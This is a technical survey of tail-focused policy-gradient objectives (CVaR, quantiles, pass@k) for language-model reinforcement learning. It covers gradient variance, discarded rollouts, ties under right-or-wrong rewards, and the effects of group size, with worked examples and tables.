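# Gradient variance and wasted samples in tail-focused policy optimization for language models

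## Background on policy gradients, tail objectives and group sampling

Reinforcement learning is the stage of a language model's training in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimiser makes the better-rated answers more probable. The usual aim is a higher average score, but some users care more about the extremes. A company that runs a medical chatbot worries about the rare dangerous reply, and a programmer who samples fifty versions of a function needs only one that passes the tests. A training goal that depends mainly on the lowest or the highest scores is called a tail objective. Because few of the sampled answers fall in the tail, each update relies on little data and is noisier, and much of the computation used for sampling has no effect on the model.

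### From sampled answers to an update

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x.

In one training step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples one or more complete answers, or rollouts, for each. Every rollout gets a reward R. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), R comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics and code, a verifier program checks the final result or runs unit tests, and usually returns 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Many set-ups also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting model. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Back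 to Basics* that the text loses coherence without this penalty.

The optimiser now has to turn rewards into changes of the model's weights, and nobody can differentiate a unit test with respect to those weights. The score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE, avoids the problem. The expected reward on a prompt is the sum of π(y|x) R(y) over all possible answers. Only π depends on the weights, and ∇π = π ∇log π, so

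∇E[R] = Σ R(y) ∇π(y|x) = E[R ∇log π(y|x)].

The last expression is an average over answers the policy samples, so the trainer can estimate it by averaging R ∇log π over a batch of rollouts. Each rollout's term in this average pushes its log-probability up in proportion to its reward.

Subtracting a number b, the baseline, from every reward leaves the expected gradient as it was:

∇E[R] = E[(R − b) ∇log π(y|x)].

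The added term is b × E[∇log π], and E[∇log π] equals the sum of ∇π(y|x) over all answers. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. This works only if b can come outside the expectation. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) state in *Order-Grad* that b may depend on the prompt or on other rollouts, but not on the rollout whose log-probability gradient it multiplies. The multiplier R − b is called the advantage.

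A baseline is meant to reduce gradient variance, the expected squared distance between the estimated gradient and its mean. Suppose a policy with a single weight chooses between two answers with equal probability. The answers earn rewards of 11 and 9, and ∇log π is +0.5 for the better one and −0.5 for the worse. Without a baseline, one rollout yields an estimate of either 5.5 or −4.5. The mean is 0.5, which is the true gradient, but the variance is 25. Variance falls as 1/N for N independent rollouts, so reducing the standard deviation to the size of the gradient takes 100 rollouts. With a baseline of b = 10, both answers yield exactly 0.5 and the variance is zero. In real problems some variance remains, but a baseline close to the expected reward still removes the part that comes from an offset common to all rewards.

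Ahmadian and colleagues argue that variance matters less in RLHF than in classical reinforcement learning, because pretraining has already concentrated the policy on a few plausible tokens at each step. They varied the trade-off between bias and variance in proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a separate value network to predict rewards. On models based on Llama-7B, the setting with the most variance and the least bias earned the highest training reward. But they were maximising average reward, with every rollout contributing to the update, whereas a tail objective leaves some rollouts out.

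Two widely used methods compute their baselines from a group, the N rollouts sampled for the same prompt in one training step. One of them, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), gives each rollout an advantage equal to its reward minus the mean reward of the other N − 1. The gradient estimate remains unbiased because that mean excludes the rollout's own reward (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

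Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes each response's reward, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including that response, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which limits how far repeated updates on one batch can move the policy. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls GRPO the de facto baseline for training with verifiers.

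Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that a mean that includes the rollout's own reward breaks the independence condition. This has little effect when the objective is average reward. Reward minus group mean is (N − 1)/N times the RLOO advantage, so the gradient keeps its direction in expectation but is shorter, by 12.5% when N = 8. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the gradient more, because the divisor changes from prompt to prompt. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) omit the division in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* because of this bias. With or without the division, the advantages sum to zero over the group. Takashiro and colleagues call such advantages centred, and show that centring is harder to achieve when the objective is a maximum instead of a mean.

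### Quantile, CVaR, best-of-k and pass@k

Suppose ten rollouts for one prompt earn the rewards 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 10.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all rewards | 5.4 |
| 20% quantile | Smallest reward z such that at least 20% of rewards are z or lower | 2 |
| CVaR at α = 20% | Average of the worst 20% of rewards | 1.5 |
| Best-of-3 | Expected highest reward among three rollouts | 7.75 |
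| Pass@3, with 7 or more counting as correct | Probability that at least one of three rollouts is correct | 0.71 |

The quantile is also called value at risk. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, and the fraction of outcomes it covers, α, is the risk level. The quantile marks where the bad tail begins, while CVaR measures how bad the tail is. For example, if the lowest reward dropped from 1 to −50, the quantile would stay at 2 and CVaR would fall to −24.

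The usual formula for CVaR is E[R | R ≤ quantile]. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, attach a condition to it: no single value at the quantile may carry positive probability. (They work with costs, so their bad tail is the upper one.) Right-or-wrong rewards violate that condition all the time. If nine rollouts in ten are correct, the 20% quantile is 1, every rollout satisfies R ≤ 1, and the formula returns the overall mean of 0.9. The worst two rollouts actually average 0.5. A second formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, handles ties correctly. In the version for rewards it reads

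CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)] }.

With η = 1, the example gives 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, as it should. The formula also lets an optimiser learn the cutoff. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small network that predicts η from the prompt and the risk level.

Best-of-k, also written max@K, can be calculated by counting subsets. Ten rollouts contain 120 different sets of three. The reward of 10 is the highest in 36 of them, the 8 in 28, the 7 in 21, and so on. The average reward weighted by these counts is 7.75. Pass@k is the same measure for right-or-wrong rewards. If a reward of at least 7 counts as right, three of the ten rollouts qualify, and 85 of the 120 sets contain at least one of them, so pass@3 is 0.71.

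When the true probability p of a correct answer is known, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Substituting the observed 0.3 for p gives 0.66, slightly below the estimate from counting subsets. The formula is concave in p, so using a noisy estimate of p underestimates pass@k on average, while counting subsets gives an unbiased estimate.

### Who needs which tail

Safety is the main reason for interest in the lower tail. Earlier methods kept the expected harmfulness of a model's answers under a limit, but Liu and colleagues object that this lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. For example, 90 answers that each improve by 0.1 cancel out one that gets worse by 9. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and train on CVaR to suppress rare toxic text. Liu and colleagues suggest small values of α for high-stakes settings such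 as medical or legal advice, and larger ones for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes answers less helpful and less varied. Small values also waste more rollouts. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), naive sampling throws away a share 1 − α of them, which is 19 out of every 20 at α = 5%.

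The upper tail matters when someone will sample repeatedly and can recognise a good answer with a verifier or a reward model. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) argue that ordinary training rewards each rollout separately, which favours individually safe answers over a varied set of attempts and so limits progress on harder problems. Jiang and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's probabilities already peak sharply around certain solutions, and that maximising the average reward tends to sharpen those peaks. In a bandit experiment with 100 actions, they started a policy at a peak with a reward of 0.6, when a better action had a reward of 1.0. The policy stayed at 0.6 under average-reward training, but moved to 1.0 when trained with a sufficiently strong preference for high rewards.

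Repeated sampling isn't always available, though. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) says that success on the first attempt, pass@1, often remains a hard requirement because of tight latency and cost budgets and prompts with no reliable verifier.

### Tails within a prompt and tails across prompts

All these measures are computed from a distribution of rewards, which can be defined in more than one way when training a language model. A trainer can take the tail of the rewards for answers to a single prompt, then average the result over prompts. This within-prompt tail separates better from worse answers to the same question. A trainer can also pool the rewards from many prompts and take the tail of the whole batch, but this across-prompt tail largely separates hard questions from easy ones.

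The choice of objective can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a model solves prompt A with probability 0.9 and prompt B with probability 0.1. Both probabilities depend on one shared weight, and raising it lowers A's probability at a rate of 0.3 and raises B's at a rate of 0.1. An update that helps one prompt therefore hurts the other, which Barakat and colleagues call negative interference. With right-or-wrong rewards, each objective below amounts to a different weighting of the two prompts.

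| Objective | Weight on A (easy) | Weight on B (hard) | Gradient for the shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Upper tail within each prompt (pass@4) | 0.004 | 2.916 | +0.15 |
| Lower tail within each prompt (CVaR, worst 20% of answers) | 5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Lower tail across prompts (worse half of prompts by success rate) | 0 | 2 | +0.10 |

The pass@4 weights come from differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives k(1 − p)^(k−1). Barakat and colleagues point out that on any single prompt the pass@k gradient is a non-negative multiple of the pass@1 gradient, so the two never conflict there. They can conflict only after averaging over prompts, because pass@k puts much more weight on the hard ones.

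The last two rows are both lower-tail objectives, but they move weight in opposite directions. Under the within-prompt CVaR, the worst 20% of answers to B are all wrong and stay wrong after any small improvement, so B contributes no gradient. Only prompts that the model already solves more than 80% of the time produce one.

This explains how Ren and colleagues can call their method risk-averse and Jiang and colleagues can call theirs risk-seeking, while both groups report that their choice shifts training towards hard problems and encourages exploration. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the upper tail of the answers to each prompt. Ren and colleagues bundle answers to several questions, add up the scores in each bundle, and emphasise low-scoring bundles, with cutoffs that they track from one training step to the next. A bundle of hard questions is more likely to fall below such a cutoff, so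 theirs is mainly an across-prompt tail. *RiskPO* therefore corresponds roughly to the fourth row of the table and the risk-seeking method to the second, and these rows agree in sign. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a purer across-prompt case, in which an adversarial rule shifts sampling towards the groups of prompts with the highest mean loss.

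Papers on safety don't always distinguish the two kinds of tail either. Liu and colleagues write the objective of Chaudhary and colleagues' method as a CVaR over the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts. But Chaudhary and colleagues' published algorithm generates one completion for each prompt in a batch and updates the model on the completions with the lowest returns. With only one completion per prompt, the algorithm can't select a within-prompt tail, so it selects across prompts. When a prompt is so hostile that every likely completion falls below the cutoff, the method raises the average reward on that prompt without putting extra emphasis on its worst completions.

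## Why a cutoff leaves most of a batch unused, and sometimes all of it

The ordinary policy gradient averages over every rollout. CVaR averages over only the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the edge of that fraction moves whenever the policy changes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient of such an average, along with an estimator that is still the standard one:

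∇CVaR ≈ (1/(αN)) Σ 1[Rᵢ ≤ q̂] (Rᵢ − q̂) ∇log π(yᵢ|x).

### The estimator, term by term

The cutoff q̂ estimates the α-quantile. To find it, the trainer sorts the N rewards and takes the one in position αN from the bottom, rounding up. The indicator 1[Rᵢ ≤ q̂] equals 1 for rollouts at or below the cutoff and 0 for others. The factor Rᵢ − q̂ weights each remaining rollout by its distance below the cutoff, and dividing by αN turns the sum into an average over the tail.

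The subtraction of q̂ looks like an ordinary baseline, but the trainer can't choose it freely. If f is the probability density of the reward and q the true quantile, CVaR is (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, taken over rewards up to q. A change in the model's weights changes f inside the tail and also shifts q, which adds a term (1/α) q f(q) ∇q. The tail always holds a probability of exactly α, so f(q) ∇q must equal −∫ ∇f(z) dz. Substituting this leaves

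∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (z − q) ∇f(z) dz,

and the quantile has appeared as a baseline. An arbitrary constant won't do in its place, because ∇log π averages to zero over all rollouts but not over the tail alone. Tamar and colleagues show that without the subtraction the error doesn't disappear as N grows, and that it can be arbitrarily large. With it, some bias remains because q̂ is only an estimate, but for smooth, continuous rewards the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

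For the same ten rewards as before (1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 10) and α = 20%, the cutoff is the second-lowest reward, 2. The eight rollouts above the cutoff drop out. The rollout with reward 2 is kept, but its weight is zero because it lies exactly at the cutoff. Only the rollout with reward 1 affects the model, with a weight of −1/2.

So even when all rewards differ, the number of rollouts that contribute to the gradient is αN, rounded up, minus one. If αN is 1 or less, that number is zero. At α = 5%, a group of 20 rollouts for one prompt produces no gradient, whatever their rewards.

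All the weights are also negative or zero, so the estimator directly makes only bad rollouts less probable. Good rollouts become more probable only because probabilities must sum to 1, and the update doesn't control which ones do.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives 1% to 5% as the usual range for α. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) notes that at such low levels, the trainer needs far more rollouts to match the batch size of average-reward training. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the effective sample size at αN, which makes the gradient noisier.

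### Ties inside the tail

Rollouts in the tail can also go unused. Any that earn exactly the cutoff, q̂, have a weight of zero, and if every tail rollout earns q̂, the whole gradient is zero. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat this as a separate problem from discarding rollouts above the cutoff. They note that it is particularly likely with discrete rewards and often overlooked because the theory assumes continuous ones. Tamar and colleagues make that assumption explicitly.

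Two different answers rarely get the same score from a reward model, which returns a real number, but ties are normal with a verifier, which returns only 0 or 1.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, each rewarded 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and α = 0.25. The cutoff is then the fourth-lowest reward. If four or more answers are wrong, the cutoff is 0. The correct answers are above it and are dropped, and the wrong ones are equal to it and get zero weight, so the group contributes nothing. If one, two or three answers are wrong, the cutoff is 1. No answers are dropped, but the correct ones get zero weight and each wrong one gets −1/4. If no answers are wrong, every weight is again zero.

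The true objective behaves the same way. If w is the probability of a wrong answer, CVaR is 1 − w/α when w is below α, and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is therefore 1/α times the gradient of the success rate in the first case and zero in the second, which explains the weights of 5 and 0 for prompts A and B.

The next table compares this with average-reward training that uses a group baseline. That training fails only on zero-variance groups, where the answers are all right or all wrong. The percentages follow from the binomial distribution.

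| Probability of a wrong answer | Groups of 16 with a CVaR gradient (α = 0.25) | Groups of 16 with an average-reward gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | over 99% |
| 30% | 24% | over 99% |
| 10% | 75% | 81% |
| 2% | 28% | 28% |

The 1% and 24% in the first two rows are estimation errors, since the true CVaR gradient is zero there. They occur when a group contains fewer wrong answers than usual. These errors are useful because they make wrong answers less probable, but larger groups make them rarer. At a failure rate of 50%, increasing the group size to 64 answers reduces the share of groups with a gradient from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 80,000.

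This may be acceptable for a safety objective. If a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of requests and α is 5%, the method uses every harmful reply in a large enough sample. But the model learns nothing from problems it usually gets wrong. Pooling questions can help, because the total score over several questions can take more values than 0 and 1. Ren and colleagues pool questions partly for this reason.

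### Tail barriers and blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues call such a tie a β-tail barrier. A policy has one if all its quantiles up to level β are equal, so that the worst share β of outcomes have the same return. If β is larger than α, the CVaR gradient is zero. A small change to the policy can't improve the CVaR, because the returns just above the α-quantile are the same as those below it.

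The policy may still produce excellent rollouts above the barrier, but they never reach the optimiser. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. The policy can still learn to avoid its worst outcomes without those rollouts, but learning stops when the worst outcomes are also identical.

To escape, the policy needs a lucky batch in which q̂ lies above the barrier. At least a share 1 − α of the sampled returns must then exceed the barrier, when on average only 1 − β do. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its mean, gives this a probability of at most exp(−2N(β − α)²). In any other batch the gradient is zero, the policy stays the same, and the next step has the same odds. Over n steps, the probability of ever escaping is at most

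n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

Greenberg and colleagues give an example with N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25. The exponent is then −32, so the chance of escape is below 10⁻⁷ even over a million steps. A larger batch makes escape less likely, because q̂ tends to be closer to the true quantile.

The effect appears in the Guarded Maze, an 8-by-8 maze with a short and a long route to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, which is less than the extra steps of the long route lose, so the short route has the higher average return. The long route still does better in the worst 5% of episodes.

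Each training step used 400 episodes with α = 5%, so the estimator used the worst 20. At the start, about 70% of episodes took the short route and about 10% took the long one. The agent learned to avoid the guard, and the long route's share rose to as much as 50% of a batch. No long-route episode was ever among the worst 20, so that rise can only have been a side effect of making the short route less probable.

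Other episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and earned exactly −32. After about ten steps, these episodes made up all of the worst 20 in most batches, so the gradient was zero. In the thirtieth batch, as many as 90% of episodes had this return. Most of the later change in the policy came from the optimiser's leftover momentum.

The finished agent's average return and CVaR were both −32. It did better on its own objective, CVaR, than ordinary policy-gradient training, which reached an average of 4 and a CVaR of −63. But CeSoR, the remedy that Greenberg and colleagues propose, learned the long route and reached an average of 2 and a CVaR of −7. They also trained a CVaR algorithm that learns the whole distribution of returns instead of using this estimator, and it ended at −32 as well, so the problem isn't specific to policy gradients.

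Mead and colleagues expect both blindness and vanishing gradients to be most common early in training. In a similar maze, Luo and colleagues found a flat tail when the policy was still random, because most random walks reach neither the goal nor the danger.

A language model is less likely to freeze completely than the agent in the maze. The bound assumes that the policy stays the same after a zero gradient, but when many prompts share one set of weights, updates from other prompts can change the answers to a stuck prompt, making them better or worse. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also breaks exact ties if the trainer subtracts it from the reward. However, the trainer then ranks wrong answers by how far their probabilities have drifted, which is unrelated to how wrong they are.

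In another respect, ignoring successful rollouts does more harm when training a language model than it does in the maze. A high return in the maze may only mean that the guard was absent. When a verifier checks answers to a fixed prompt, success depends on the answer itself, so the ignored rollouts are reliable examples of what works.

### The same cutoff at the top of the batch

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, turned the estimator upside down. Their task was to find a formula that fits a set of data points. A recurrent network writes formulas one symbol at a time, and each formula earns a reward between 0 and 1 for its fit. Only the best formula matters in the end, so they maximise the average reward within the best fraction ε of samples:

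∇J ≈ (1/(εN)) Σ 1[Rᵢ ≥ q̂] (Rᵢ − q̂) ∇log π(yᵢ),

where q̂ is now the (1 − ε)-quantile. The proof is the same as for CVaR with the inequality reversed. The weights are now positive or zero, so the update directly makes the best samples more probable.

They drew 1,000 formulas per step with ε = 5%, and trained on roughly the top 50. In 100 runs on each of 12 benchmark formulas, this method recovered the exact formula 83.6% of the time. The ordinary policy gradient, with separately tuned settings and the same budget of 2 million evaluations, did so 46.7% of the time. For the benchmark √x, the rates were 96% and 5%. On that benchmark, the ordinary gradient ended with the higher average reward, but its best samples stopped improving early. Discarding 95% of the samples clearly improved recovery here. The method is still in use. *A Machine Learning Framework for Uncovering Stochastic Nonlinear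 Dynamics from Noisy Data* (Bosso, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) applies it to equations of motion.

Ties matter less in this setting because the reward for fit is continuous. All invalid formulas tie at 0, but an upper-tail objective ignores the bottom of the batch. Ties matter again when rewards are right-or-wrong. With 16 answers and ε = 0.25, there is a gradient only when one to four answers are correct. Training with the risk-seeking cutoff therefore uses prompts that the model rarely solves and ignores those it often solves, while CVaR does the opposite.

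### Whether the excluded rollouts are wasted

The excluded rollouts are useful only for locating the cutoff. In the example with ten rewards, a trainer who saw only the rewards 1 and 2 couldn't know that they were the worst 20%. Each excluded rollout supplies very little information, because all that matters is that its reward lies above the cutoff. Changing the reward of 10 to 1,000 wouldn't change the update.

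Estimating the cutoff accurately helps, because the error in q̂ contributes the largest term in Greenberg and colleagues' bound on the estimator's bias. But the estimate doesn't require most of a batch. In the maze, CeSoR estimates the cutoff from 80 of its 400 episodes and draws the other 320 under harder conditions.

Rearranging the weight gives the excluded rollouts a second use. The weight 1[R ≤ q̂](R − q̂) equals min(R, q̂) − q̂, which is a reward capped at q̂ with q̂ as its baseline. This form covers all rollouts, not only the tail, so the trainer may choose another baseline. Capping the ten rewards at 2 leaves one reward of 1 and nine of 2, with a mean of 1.9. With that mean as the baseline, the worst rollout has an advantage of −0.9 and each of the others +0.1. Mead and colleagues train on capped returns and prove that the best policy for these returns is also the best policy for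 CVaR if the cap is set to that policy's own α-quantile.

So the zero weights above the cutoff are partly a result of the choice of baseline. Capping doesn't help with ties, though. When four or more of the 16 mathematics answers are wrong, the cap is 0, all 16 capped rewards are 0, and the group still contributes nothing. Capping also doesn't favor one success over another, since rewards of 4 and 10 both become 2, and CVaR is by definition the same for either.

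Learning more from the successes requires information beyond the final reward. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) train a network to predict quantiles of the remaining return from each state. The network learns from every sampled step, including those in successful episodes, and its predictions guide the policy. This approach is probably harder to use when a verifier scores a long answer only at the end.

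*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) studies decisions about when to stop, such as when to exercise a financial option. The price path doesn't depend on the decision, so the trainer can see what stopping at any other time would have earned. An episode above the cutoff can therefore still contribute to training through the worse times at which the policy might have stopped. In text generation, by contrast, the trainer must sample and score an alternative answer to learn its reward.

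## How much variance a cutoff adds to the gradient

How much noise a cutoff adds to the gradient depends on α, the number of rollouts, and how the trainer finds the cutoff.

### The 1/α law

Suppose the trainer already knows the true quantile q. Each rollout then contributes the term

g = (1/α) 1[R ≤ q] (R − q) ∇log π(y|x),

and the gradient estimate is the average of N such terms. Only a share α of them come from the tail. In the expected value, the factor 1/α cancels this share. The variance depends on squares, so it contains 1/α² times α, and a factor of 1/α remains:

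Var(g) = M/α − ‖∇CVaR‖², with M = E[(R − q)² ‖∇log π‖² | R ≤ q].

M is the second moment inside the tail. If M and the gradient stay roughly constant as α falls, halving α doubles the variance, and the trainer needs twice as many rollouts for the same precision. The lower-tail gradient that Ren and colleagues derive for language models has the same leading factor, so its variance scales the same way.

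Variance alone can mislead, because it also shrinks when the gradient shrinks. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* therefore uses relative variance, the variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The paper proves that the relative variance of the CVaR gradient is of order 1/(αN), under assumptions that include a bound on the ratio of M to that squared length. In a test on a 4-by-4 grid world, the relative variance rose as α approached zero, consistent with this result.

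The 1/α factor also appears beyond this estimator. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) studied supervised learning with convex losses, where CVaR is the average loss on the worst examples. The number of gradient evaluations their method needs for a given accuracy grows as 1/α, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

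The extra noise would disappear if every rollout came from the tail. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling from the tail itself reduces the variance to at most α times what it was. This makes each tail rollout 1/α times as likely as before, so the trainer multiplies the rollout's gradient term by α to compensate. The variance is then M − ‖∇CVaR‖², with M no longer divided by α.

The proof assumes that the error in the quantile is negligible. If the estimated cutoff is too low, some rollouts that should count never appear in the sample, and reweighting cannot restore them. Language models also offer no direct way to sample from the tail of their answers. Generating answers and keeping the bad ones takes 1/α rollouts for each one kept, which brings back the original factor. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* instead trains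 a second model to produce low-reward answers.

### A Gaussian example

Suppose a rollout is a single number x drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Its reward is x, and μ is the policy's only parameter, so ∇log π = x − μ. Raising μ by 0.1 raises every reward by 0.1, so the average reward and the average of the worst 5% also rise by 0.1. Both therefore have a gradient of 1.

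For the average reward, with μ as the baseline, each rollout gives the gradient estimate (x − μ)², which has mean 1 and variance 2.

For CVaR at α = 5%, the cutoff lies a = 1.645 below the mean. The moments of a truncated normal distribution give

M = 3 + a² − a φ(a)/α = 3 + 2.706 − 3.393 = 2.313,

where φ(a) = 0.103 is the height of the normal density at the cutoff. The variance per rollout is 2.313/0.05 − 1, or about 45. That is about 23 times the variance for the average reward, so CVaR needs about 23 times as many rollouts for equal precision. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes 200 rollouts for the average reward and about 4,500 for CVaR.

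| Risk level α | M | Variance per rollout | Rollouts needed, relative to average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.53 | 12 | 6 times |
| 10% | 2.39 | 23 | 11 times |
| 5% | 2.31 | 45 | 23 times |
| 1% | 2.21 | 220 | 110 times |

M hardly changes, so the variance follows the 1/α law closely. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the same numbers apply to the best 5% of rewards.

If the trainer could sample directly from the tail, the variance at α = 5% would be 2.31 − 1 = 1.31. This is 34 times lower than the 45 without tail sampling, more than the guaranteed factor of 20. It is also lower than the variance for the average reward.

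A better baseline helps much less. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) shows that the quantile is the only baseline that keeps the gradient unbiased when only tail rollouts have nonzero weight. Capping the rewards at q allows other baselines, but the best constant baseline only lowers the variance from 45 to 39. Most of the noise comes from tail rollouts being rare, which a baseline can't change.

### Estimating the cutoff from a small group

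In practice the trainer has to estimate the cutoff, usually from the same rollouts. In the Gaussian example this lowers the variance, from 45/N to about 26/N when N is large. The number of rollouts below a known quantile varies from batch to batch, but the number below an estimated one is always αN, rounded up, minus one.

The price is bias. In this example, each rollout below the cutoff adds 1/(αN) to the estimate on average, wherever the cutoff happens to lie. The expected estimate is therefore

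(⌈αN⌉ − 1)/(αN)

instead of 1, where ⌈αN⌉ is αN rounded up. The next table gives the results for α = 5%.

| Group size N | Rollouts with weight | Expected CVaR gradient (true value 1) | Standard deviation | Standard deviation for average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 12 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

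Groups of 8 and 16 rollouts give no gradient estimate. With 32 rollouts, the standard deviation of the estimate is larger than the expected gradient. A group of 64 gives an almost unbiased estimate, but it uses only three of the rollouts and is noisier than an average-reward estimate from eight rollouts.

In this example, the bias only shortens the gradient, which a higher learning rate would offset as long as at least one rollout counts. In general, the bias also changes the gradient's direction, because a cutoff estimated from a small group often marks the wrong risk level. In a group of 32, the cutoff for α = 5% is the second-lowest reward. In nine groups out of ten, its true rank is between the worst 1% and the worst 14% of all possible rewards. The update follows the CVaR gradient for whichever level the cutoff hits. With the 400 episodes per step that Greenberg and colleagues use, the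 range is roughly 3% to 7%.

The 1/√N bound on the bias is of little use for a group of 16 because its constant is unspecified. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) also assumes a positive density of rewards at the quantile, so its bound doesn't cover right-or-wrong rewards.

Levy and colleagues report a more encouraging result, bounding the bias in the CVaR of the loss by a term of order 1/√(αn) for a batch of n examples. When they trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large image collection, the bias was negligible even at n = 10. This probably doesn't carry over to groups of ten rollouts. In supervised learning the examples don't depend on the model's parameters, so the trainer can differentiate the losses of the worst examples directly, with weights that always sum to 1. If αn is below 1, the single worst example gets all the weight.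 The policy-gradient estimator instead weights each rollout by its distance below the cutoff, so the rollout that defines the cutoff gets no weight.

Sampling more prompts doesn't remove the bias either when the objective uses a within-prompt tail, as Liu and colleagues' does. Suppose a trainer samples 16 answers to each of 100 prompts and estimates a separate 5% cutoff for each prompt. All 100 gradients are zero, so their average is too. If the trainer knew the cutoffs, and the rewards for each prompt followed the Gaussian example, the same 1,600 answers would give an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.17. A network that predicts the cutoff from the prompt, like the one Liu and colleagues train, can come close to this result if its predictions are accurate.

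Pooling all 1,600 answers gives 79 of them some weight, but the objective then becomes the tail across prompts. The remaining option is to raise α. For more than ten answers to lie at or below the cutoff, α must exceed 16% in a group of 64. In a group of 16 it must exceed 62%, which is too large a share of the answers to call a tail.

### Groups without a success

For an upper-tail objective with right-or-wrong rewards, the main difficulty is sampling any correct rollouts. If each rollout is correct with probability p, the probability that a group of N contains none is (1 − p)^N. All the group's rewards are then 0, and no weighting of them can produce a gradient. The figures for p = 0.01 are as follows.

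| Group size N | Probability of no success | Average number of successes | Prompts with a gradient, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 0.16 | 149 |
| 64 | 53% | 0.64 | 474 |
| 256 | 8% | 2.56 | 924 |

Larger groups are less likely to be empty, but each success still takes 100 rollouts on average. A budget of 4,096 rollouts yields about 41 successes whether the trainer draws 256 groups of 16 or 16 groups of 256. Those successes are spread over about 38 prompts with groups of 16, but only about 15 with groups of 256.

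Average-reward training has the same empty groups, so the upper-tail objective doesn't cause them. On a single prompt, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). If p were known, multiplying the pass@1 estimate by that factor would scale the gradient and its noise equally, leaving the relative variance unchanged.

The same is true of CVaR when the probability w of a wrong answer is below α, because its estimator is then 1/α times the ordinary estimator with a baseline of 1. The relative variance is of order 1/(wN) for both objectives, so the 1/α law doesn't apply here. Most of the tail consists of correct answers with zero weight, and the ratio of M to the squared gradient doesn't stay bounded as w falls.

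The gradient does get noisier when the trainer averages over prompts. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01. Under pass@16, each easy prompt has a weight of about 0.0005 and each hard prompt about 13.8. Almost the whole update depends on the hard prompts, and 85% of their groups of 16 samples contain no correct answers. Average-reward training would also use the easy prompts, where nearly every group contains both correct and wrong answers.

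### A controlled test of bias and variance

Parmas and colleagues measured the trade-off between bias and variance in a case where they could calculate the true gradient. They drew x from a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and variance 1, set the reward to −x², and estimated the gradient of the 20% CVaR with respect to μ.

The OrderGrad estimator separates the number of rollouts, N, from the order-statistic size, k, which is the number of rewards it compares at a time. At α = 20% and k = 5, the objective is the expected lowest of five rewards. At k = 100, it is the expected average of the lowest 20 out of 100, which is closer to CVaR. The estimator is unbiased for the objective at the chosen k, so any bias relative to CVaR comes from the difference between that objective and CVaR.

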